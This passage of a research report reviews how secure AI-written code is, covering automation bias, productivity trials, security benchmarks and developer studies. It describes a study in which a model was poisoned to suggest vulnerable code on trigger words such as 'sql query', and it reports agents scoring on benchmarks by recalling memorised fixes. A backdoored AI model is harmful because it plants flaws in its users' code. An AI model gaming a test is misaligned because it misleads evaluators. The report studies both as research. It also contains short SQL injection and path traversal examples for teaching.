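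The students also relied on the aid too much, even though they underestimated it. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People may therefore fail to check a tool even when they have a low opinion of it, which fits the finding that many developers doubt AI code and still don't always review it. Students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

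In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work with an aid, either alone or in pairs. Neither a second person, nor training that told students they must verify the aid's advice, nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each recommendation made a significant difference to either kind of error. Students who learned about automation bias itself made fewer commission errors, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

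The first experiment is strong evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things, because students without one faced the same events. The size of the effect in code review is much less certain. The students had little at stake and had only just learned the task. They could also check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, and developers have no such gauge for security. People probably skip a check more often when it is harder, but professionals who answer for the result may take more care.

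Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied accountability among professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. A company that names a developer as responsible for AI-generated code therefore can't assume that the developer will read it more closely.

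People who are inclined by temperament to rely on automation may be better at noticing when it fails. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a machine performs. A team's most vocal sceptic may therefore not be its best reviewer of AI code.

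#### Too little trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out terms that researchers still use for people's mistakes with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. Disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers haven't accounted for how rare the danger is.

A scanner can catch most vulnerabilities even though most of its warnings are false. In a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 1,000 code changes contain a vulnerability, and a scanner flags 90% of the vulnerable changes and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 27 correct warnings and 97 false ones, so nearly four out of five warnings are wrong. A developer who sees this may start to dismiss all the warnings, including the correct ones. Without the best source of evidence about flaws in AI code, the developer may go on trusting that code too much.

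Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without giving enough thought to how well people will perform afterwards. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If a manager buys a coding agent and then gives reviewers five times as much code to read, the reviewers can't check it carefully, whatever they believe about AI.

### Misjudging a tool in daily use

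People can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work even after many hours of using it. The best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, though it concerns speed rather than security. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which the developers had worked on for an average of five years.

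The developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models of the time. After the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

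| Forecast or result | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. The trial was small, and the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 2% to 39% more time. But even if the true increase was 2%, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would still have been off by 22 percentage points.

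The developers knew how long each task had taken because they recorded the times themselves. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they couldn't compare the same task with and without AI, because nobody did a task twice. Security has the same problem, since a developer who accepts AI code never sees the code they would have written instead.

Some developers said AI made their work easier, and they may have mistaken that ease for speed. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so modest practice didn't turn the slowdown into a speedup.

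#### What the follow-up changed

The measured slowdown is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up begun the previous August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

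METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected most from it tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

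Some of this selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant recalled holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not have applied to all of the developers' work, even in early 2025.

The follow-up changed the best estimate of how AI affects speed, but it didn't overturn the finding that developers had misjudged the effect. That finding still comes from a study of 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains in the same group on the same measure. AI tools probably do save time now, so developers who say so today may well be right but still misjudge how much.

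In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may come from work that people would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that is quick to build with AI but matters little to the project. That dashboard is also one more program that can contain a vulnerability.

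METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and adjusted their estimates closer to the truth, though they may have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. If that explanation is right, reading about other people's misjudgements can correct an estimate that personal experience has left too high.

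Becker and colleagues' trial makes it more plausible that developers also misjudge security, because vulnerabilities are much harder to observe than time. But none of this proves that they do, and the trial doesn't show whether their errors would be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Direct evidence has to come from experiments that measure both the security of people's code and their confidence in it, as Perry and colleagues did on a small scale.

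### When past performance justifies the expectation

Expecting AI to reduce risk is reasonable when someone has looked for failures in a way that would have found them. Suppose specialists test every database query that a team's assistant writes, and after 300 queries they have found fewer SQL injection flaws than in the team's earlier work. The team can then expect the assistant's next query to be safer than a developer's. But the team has learned much less about whether the assistant writes code that checks who is allowed to read an invoice.

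Experience with an AI tool also goes out of date as the tool changes. Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for how closely a person's trust follows changes in a system's ability over time. A new model may avoid mistakes that its predecessor made, or an agent may gain permission to change settings that the old assistant never touched. A developer who saw a chatbot write dangerous code in 2023 and has refused to use AI since may now trust it too little, while a colleague with a long run of good results may trust it too much, because both are judging today's tool by an earlier one.

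Skipping a check can be reasonable even when the code may well be flawed. For a prototype that holds no real data, a review that costs $100 might have a 1% chance of preventing a $2,000 loss, so it would save only $20 on average. For a payment page, where the loss might be $500,000, the same review would save $5,000 on average. The developer may be just as confident in the payment page's code, but skipping the review is justified only if the chance that it would prevent the loss is below 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the 1% assumed here.

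## How secure AI-written code is when it is tested

When researchers give AI models coding tasks with both a safe and an unsafe solution, the models still often write the unsafe one. The best coding agents have improved quickly in 2026, but on tasks taken from real vulnerabilities, more than half of their working code contains the flaw. Few researchers have checked whether people would do better on the same tasks.

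### How a security test works

A security benchmark is a fixed set of coding tasks, together with a way to check the answers for vulnerabilities. Suppose one task is to complete a function that returns the account with a given name. A model could write:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

This works for an ordinary name such as Maria but is open to SQL injection. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the database receives this command:

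```sql
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets every account. A safe answer sends the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as code:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both answers would pass a test that looks up Maria. A researcher can tell them apart by scanning the code or attacking it. A static analysis tool looks for any path that carries a visitor's input into the database command. An exploit test starts the program, sends the malicious name and checks whether other people's accounts come back.

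A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove it is safe, because a different attack might work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the pass rate in such tests as an upper bound on security. Scanners can also miss flaws, and they can raise false alarms.

Researchers also have to check that the program works. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that a program that does nothing passes every security test. Stricter benchmarks therefore count an answer as a success only if it works and resists the attacks.

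### Short pieces of code

Pearce and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2021. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026), which compares such studies, reports that Pearce's team gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios, which produced 1,689 programs in C, Python and the hardware language Verilog. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Pearce's team built the scenarios around 25 of the most dangerous CWE types, so the figure applies to code where a serious mistake was likely, not to Copilot's output in general.

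Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, used scenarios derived from those to compare seven tools: Claude 3, GPT-4o, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. They gave each tool the same 81 requests for Python code. One request was for a function that opens an image whose name comes from the web address. Gemini's function opened whatever file the visitor named, so a visitor could request `../../etc/passwd` and read a system file outside the image folder. The watsonx code used a ready-made function that only opens files inside the folder.

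All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. The severity finding largely reflects the choice of tasks, because Morkonda and colleagues rated each flaw by its CWE type, and 75 of the 81 requests targeted types rated critical or high. They also used GPT-4o, one of the models under test, to look for six of the twelve types, so it helped check the answers, including its own. The tools are now old, and the comparison is less useful for choosing a tool than for showing that the same request can produce safe code from one tool and unsafe code from another.

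Veracode, a security company that sells code scanners, has repeated one test on successive models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The average security pass rate was 55% in Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) and 56% a year later in its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

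That average hides very large differences, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) breaks down by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker could do | Security pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | Read or change the database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in other visitors' browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | Add false entries to the program's log | 12% |

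The average depends on which flaws Veracode chose to test as well as on the models. Testing only the first two types would have given a pass rate of about 85%, and testing only the last two about 14%. The four rates average 49%, not 56%, even though each type has the same number of tasks. Veracode presumably drew the figures from different sets of models or weighted them differently.

Veracode concludes that the security of AI-written code has stopped improving. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came first in summer 2026 with 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62%. Six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. Older models had scored slightly higher the previous autumn, with 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 (Veracode, 2025). The four-point gap between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.5 is only about three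 of the 80 tasks, which is too small to show a decline, but the results do support the conclusion that newer models had made little progress on these particular flaws by the summer.

### Whole applications and coding agents

Most developers now use AI for more than filling in one short function, so newer benchmarks set larger tasks and test the finished programs with attacks. *BAXBENCH* (2025) covers back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks (ready-made code that developers build on).

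One scenario is an online calculator. A functional test sends the sum 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that the answer is 5. One exploit sends program code instead of a sum and checks whether the server runs it. Another sends `10**10**10`, a number so large that calculating it could tie up the server. In the original test, the best model produced a correct and secure back end in 35% of tasks.

SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses real projects. Its tasks involve code that developers once changed to fix a vulnerability. An agent has to write that code anew, and hidden tests check whether the old flaw has returned. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version with 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and the company's later posts record a rapid rise in scores:

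| Month in 2026 | Model and agent | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 in Cursor | 48.0% | 14.5% | 30% |
| March | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| April | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June | Claude Fable 5 in Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

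The June result comes from *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), and the September results come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). The last column, calculated from the two before it, matters because an agent can raise its security score just by getting more programs to work. The top score more than doubled between February and September, partly because more programs worked and partly because working programs became more likely to be secure.

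So AI-written code is still getting more secure in some settings. Veracode's results average many models that answer once, without tools, while Endor Labs' top scores come from the best agents, which can read a project and run its tests. Even so, 57% of Fable 5.1's working programs failed the security tests, so a developer who accepted its code because it worked would have accepted a vulnerability more often than not.

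Some of the successes may come from memory, because the tasks and their original fixes are public and a model may have seen the fixes during training. Compagna treats a recalled or copied fix as cheating and removes it from the score. This cut Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra's score did not change, because an AI judge cleared all 16 of its suspicious answers. A judge can miss a memorised fix, so the remaining scores may still somewhat overstate how secure the models' code would be on new tasks.

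Wu and colleagues published an even harder test in October. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and turned each into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security. Six agents produced working code in between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of the tasks. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose own model, Qwen, finished in the middle of the six.

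One failure shows how such a flaw gets past careful testing. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild a Java feature that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format. It wrote its own checks, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used the default YAML reader, which attackers can abuse by uploading a file that chooses what kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader and passed.

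The agents did best where the defence was part of writing good code. They secured 34.3% of tasks about memory safety, where a program must not read or write outside the space set aside for its data. The figure was only 0.7% for information exposure, where a program must withhold data from unauthorised people. The need to check a list's size is clear from the code itself, but the code may not show who should see a customer's phone number. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents avoid vulnerabilities as a side effect of good coding, without anticipating how attackers will use the finished program.

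### Why one model gets very different scores

The same model can look fairly secure on one benchmark and very insecure on another:

| Model | Veracode, short functions | Endor Labs, real projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 22.4% to 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 14.5% to 20.7% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Endor Labs gives no credit for secure code that doesn't work, while Veracode passes any code in which its scanner finds no flaw. The tasks also differ. Models usually avoid two of the four types of flaw that Veracode tests, whereas Endor Labs covers 77 CWE types and draws its tasks from places where real projects had security flaws.

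Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices, while Veracode's tasks don't mention security. That should make Endor Labs' scores higher, so the difference in instructions can't explain this gap. When Wu and colleagues retested four agents with a one-sentence security reminder, the scores of three rose by 15 to 22 percentage points.

The ranges in the table come from running the same model in different agents. An agent's software determines, among other things, which tools the model can use and how it receives the project's files. Claude Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, where it often ran out of time. A company that chooses a model by its benchmark score may therefore get quite different results if its developers use a different agent from the one in the benchmark.

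In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. The scores depended mostly on the framework, not the agent. Many frameworks, for example, automatically neutralise code that visitors type into a page, so an agent that does nothing to prevent cross-site scripting may still produce a safe page. Testing functions in isolation can miss this protection and overstate the model's risk in software built on such a framework.

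The code already in a project has an even larger effect. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They made two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. They then ran each finished program on an input known to crash it if the flaw was present.

Insecure surrounding code lowered the share of secure answers by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42% on the same tasks. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. When asked to review the code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases.

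The experiment covered only 20 tasks from five projects, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In a second experiment, where the neighbouring code was complete and the agents had no need to consult it, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 7.8 points. Still, a team with a well-kept codebase and a team with a neglected one can disagree about whether the same model writes secure code, even if both describe their experience accurately.

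### The missing human baseline

Veracode's 44% failure rate would show that AI is worse than people only if experienced developers failed fewer of the same 80 tasks, also without any mention of security. The average model would be safer than developers who failed 60% of them, but much less safe than developers who failed 20%. Log injection is easy to overlook, so many human programmers might also fail the tasks that test for it.

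Veracode's 44% is the failure rate on tasks that each invite one of four flaws. It isn't the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable, although Veracode has written that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". If only one in ten functions in a company's software invited one of these flaws, and models failed at the same rate there, 4.4% of all functions would contain one.

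Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities have a different problem, which is that they include only tasks somebody got wrong. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test only if the project's original, vulnerable code failed it, so the programmers who wrote that code would score 0%, against 25.1% for the best agent. This gap doesn't show that the agent is better than people, because other programmers would probably also score above 0% on the same tasks.

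Wu and colleagues also picked the hardest public vulnerabilities available to them in each language. Some tasks depend on a policy that the instructions leave out, such as what data a user may see. A human developer who received only those instructions might fail as often as the agents did, though in a real job the developer could ask a colleague.

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot at points in C and C++ projects where people had introduced a vulnerability, and found that it reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of cases. Copilot therefore didn't repeat every human mistake, but this doesn't show that it writes more secure code than people do, because the researchers chose only cases where people had failed. Mahmud and colleagues also note that the study didn't compare people and AI on the same task.

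#### People and AI on the same tasks

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* compares 787,562 pairs of functions. The researchers took human-written functions from open-source projects, had older AI models write new versions from the short descriptions that came with the originals, and checked both with a scanner. The results differed by language. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings than the human versions, and the warnings were more severe. In C, the human versions had more high-severity warnings about memory safety.

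The pairs aren't perfectly matched. A human function in a mature project may have gone through years of corrections, while the AI version is a first attempt. The AI versions were also only about half as long, which could mean they were simpler or left out necessary checks. The researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found security warnings in about a third of its answers, so the problem isn't limited to old models. But they drew those tasks from an especially error-prone collection, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the model goes wrong in ordinary work.

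Mahmud and colleagues used 851 programming-contest tasks in C++, with 1,695 human solutions and 7,223 from three older models whose weights anyone can download. They checked the programs in several ways:

| Method | What it does | Flagged AI programs | Flagged human programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | Scans the code without running it | 34% to 46% | 45% |
| Clang-tidy | Scans the code without running it | 28% to 34% | 59% |
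| Sanitizers | Watch for memory and arithmetic errors while the program runs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checker | Searches by logic for any input that causes an error | 57% | 60% |

A researcher who used only one of these methods could have reported that AI code was worse than human code, about the same, or better. The sanitizers provide the strongest evidence against the AI programs because they record errors that occur when the code runs. After adjusting for code length and test results, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that the odds of such an error were about twice as high for AI code (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.0). But sanitizers can only catch errors on the inputs tested. The model checker also considers other inputs, and its results showed human code to be slightly more error-prone, although it gave a conclusive result for fewer than half of the programs.

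The comparison favours people in one respect, because all the human solutions had passed the contest's judging, while the AI programs were unfiltered and some didn't compile. Contest programs also differ from most commercial software in that they rarely have to protect passwords or keep users' data separate. The study is good evidence that those three models made more memory and arithmetic errors than successful contestants, but it isn't conclusive about current agents that build web applications.

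A fairer test would give professional developers and current agents the same instructions, let both use their normal tools, and run the same hidden attacks on everything they submitted. It would also exclude tasks chosen because a person or a model had failed them. Experiments with human participants come closest, but most have been small and studied people using AI rather than AI working alone.

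For a company, the relevant baseline is its own staff. An agent that fails 30% of tasks could be an improvement for a team that fails 40% but make things worse for one that fails 10%. The company could find out which applies by running a test with a few dozen tasks from its own work, which would also account for its frameworks and existing code.

### AI-written code in real projects

Benchmarks test code that nobody has reviewed, whereas developers have usually reviewed or edited the code in a real project. Fu and colleagues audited Copilot-written snippets from public GitHub projects, where developers had already rejected some suggestions and corrected others. The result reflects the combined work of the tool and its users, which is closer to what a company gets. However, the audit relied on developers labelling code as AI-written, and those who do may be more careful than those who don't.

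An earlier scan found vulnerabilities in 12.1% of AI-attributed GitHub files, much lower than Veracode's 44%, but the two figures are compatible. Many files do nothing that an attacker could exploit, while every Veracode task offers an opportunity for a flaw. Developers may also have removed some vulnerabilities before publishing the files.

An audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, cited by Jha and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with 12.1%, because an application contains many files. If each of 20 files independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flawed file would be 1 − 0.879²⁰, or about 92%. If human-written files were flawed half as often, about 71% of human-written applications of that size would still contain a vulnerability. A high share of flawed applications is therefore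 weak evidence about the quality of AI code unless similar human-written applications are audited too.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have counted the CVE records that they could trace to AI tools. This avoids a benchmark's artificial tasks, but it is bound to miss many cases, because the CVE list covers little in-house software and researchers can't trace a flaw to an AI tool that left no mark on the code.

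A rising count also doesn't show that AI code is getting worse. Suppose AI tools write 10,000 published changes in one year and 40,000 in the next, and one change in 1,000 leads to a CVE record in both years. The count rises from 10 to 40, although the code is as secure as before. Even if the tools improved and only one change in 2,000 led to a record in the second year, the count would still double to 20. It would rise further if developers labelled AI-written code more diligently or AI reviewers found more of the flaws.

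To learn whether AI-written code is riskier, researchers would have to compare its vulnerabilities per unit of code with those of human code of similar age and purpose. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar comparison group to study code quality and maintenance. It compares changes that agents submitted on their own with changes that people submitted to the same projects, so both had to fit the same codebases.

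## What happens when developers use AI on security tasks

Two experiments published in 2026 compared the code that developers wrote with and without AI, and neither found a statistically significant difference in security. In both, developers tended to overestimate the security of their code, whether or not they had used AI. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the studies also set different tasks, and most of them were small.

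### Four early experiments

The 2023 experiment was the one by Perry and colleagues, with 33 people who had a Codex assistant and 14 who didn't. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers told everyone that the problems were security-related. These are the shares of each group that produced a secure answer:

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
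|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

According to the abstract, the assistant's users wrote "significantly less secure code", but the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task once the researchers corrected for testing five. The encryption task came closest to significance. About half of the people with the assistant wrote a clearly insecure answer, compared with 14% of the others, a group so small that each person counts for seven percentage points. One participant, given code that encrypted a message properly but didn't return the authentication tag, assumed the tag wasn't needed. The tag is extra data that reveals whether someone has altered the message.

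*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a more reassuring result with a weaker Codex model. The researchers randomly divided 58 students into two equal groups, gave them two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and provided one group with code suggestions. Three of the researchers searched every program for bugs by hand and found that students with suggestions produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the other group's.

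The 10% is a limit chosen in advance, not an estimate of the increase. Sandoval and colleagues used a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than that limit. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new treatment's side effects aren't much worse than the old one's. If students without suggestions wrote 20 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, for instance, the test would rule out a rate above 22 for students with suggestions. The researchers borrowed the limit from medicine and acknowledged that software security has no agreed figure. The students with suggestions also wrote about 13% more lines for the same program, so a rate at the limit would have meant about 25% more bugs per program.

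One student accepted a suggestion that copied an item's description into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, even though the student's own file defined a maximum length at the top. The code passed the basic tests, but a very long item name would have overwritten adjacent memory. Among students who had AI suggestions, 63% of the bugs were in code they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. These figures don't show whether the students or the model made mistakes at a higher rate, because that depends on how much of the code each contributed.

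In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all of them students, write two programs in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The researchers told them to write secure code and scored each program by the share of possible vulnerabilities it avoided. On the easier task, a sign-in function, the median score was 82 out of 100 in both groups. On the harder task, which involved processing a file of transactions, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

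Later papers often cite this as evidence that Copilot improves security on complex tasks. But the medians differ by one and a half of the twelve possible vulnerabilities, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who completed both tasks, eight did better with Copilot and nine without it. Asare and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that the study can't confirm, which is that people struggling with a hard problem may stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before.

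#### A tool that was wrong on purpose

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers notice when an AI tool suggests vulnerable code. They trained a model to do so whenever a request contained certain ordinary words, such as "sql query". Thirty professional developers then completed three Python tasks. Ten used the model to generate code from a description, ten used it to complete code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security or that the model had been tampered with.

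| Flaw in the finished code | Generated from a description | Completed while typing | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The tool did the most harm where developers would otherwise have got the answer right. Only one person without a tool chose a weak encryption mode, but eight of the ten who generated code did. The tool had no such effect on SQL injection, because nearly everyone without it made that mistake too. Expertise helped only some of the time, as two of the four cybersecurity specialists who generated code accepted every insecure suggestion.

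This experiment shows that developers often miss a tool's mistakes, but it didn't measure how often an ordinary tool makes them. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students, about why they trusted or distrusted AI tools. Most talked about whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security.

### Two experiments with working developers

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They recruited 159 developers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and split them into three groups of 53, who worked without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Everyone had to build part of a website where people can register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers told them to pay attention to security, but not that the study compared AI tools.

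The researchers gave each working program one point for every one of five common flaws it avoided. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences among the three groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.077), and neither was the difference between paid Gemini and no AI (p = 0.065). The average conceals large differences between types of flaw:

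| Share of programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Almost nobody prevented cross-site request forgery, with or without AI. In this attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, such as one to delete a link. Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and database queries, where the safe method is standard and easy to name. One developer misremembered how to pass values safely to the database, and Gemini corrected the mistake.

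Jost and colleagues found that programming experience significantly improved security and concluded that Gemini can't fully replace it. The data support the first claim better than the second. An increase of one standard deviation in experience, or about five years, raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% according to the paper's results table, or 43% according to its text. Paid Gemini raised the odds by an estimated 54%, equivalent to six to ten extra years of experience. The estimate for Gemini is much less certain, but it gives no reason to think experience matters more than the tool.

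The comparison has another weakness. The researchers scored only working programs, which excluded twelve people from the free Gemini group, six from the group without AI and three from the paid Gemini group. If those excluded also knew the least about security, leaving them out would have made the free version look better than it was.

#### More working code, equally insecure

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied a narrower skill, the use of security APIs. These are ready-made sets of functions for jobs such as encryption, and developers can easily set them up incorrectly. Forty-four professional developers each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The researchers told the developers that their work would be evaluated for both correctness and security.

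The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got it working, compared with 10 of 22 without, a large and statistically significant benefit.

Security didn't improve in the same way. Every program the researchers evaluated had at least one flaw, and Copilot had no significant effect on which flaws appeared. In the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. None of the 44 developers checked that the server's identity certificate belonged to the server they wanted to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different website could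 have impersonated that server.

"No fully secure program" is a strict standard, since a program fails if it lacks even one protection. That standard also makes this experiment poor at detecting a difference between the groups, because when everyone makes the same mistake, the results can't show whether Copilot makes it slightly more or less likely.

Copilot may still have changed how much insecure software would reach users. Twelve of the Gmail programs written without it didn't fully work, compared with only two of those written with it. A company wouldn't normally release a program that doesn't work, so if the working programs are equally insecure, a tool that doubles their number also doubles the number of insecure programs a company could release.

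### What developers leave out of their requests

Developers rarely ask AI tools for secure code, even when they know that someone will check. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, seven of the 44 participants mentioned security in their prompts. Five of these had just copied a phrase about connecting "securely" from the task description, so only two had raised the subject deliberately. In the study by Perry and colleagues, about 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety.

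The two developers who did ask about security had different results. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but it still produced code that accepted any certificate, with a note that this needed replacing before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot fixed the problem. The other asked for a security review of a finished Gmail program, received several recommendations and submitted the program without acting on them.

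Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the saved chats of 38 participants and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the outdated protocol in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42% of cases. In the Gmail task, it neither added nor mentioned three protections that every program lacked. Developers could therefore have easily fixed some flaws by making this request themselves, but their programs would still not have been secure.

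Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied what developers do when nobody asks for security. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about how they handle security and AI, then watched 14 of them use Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task of their choice, such as writing code that updates a user's profile. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

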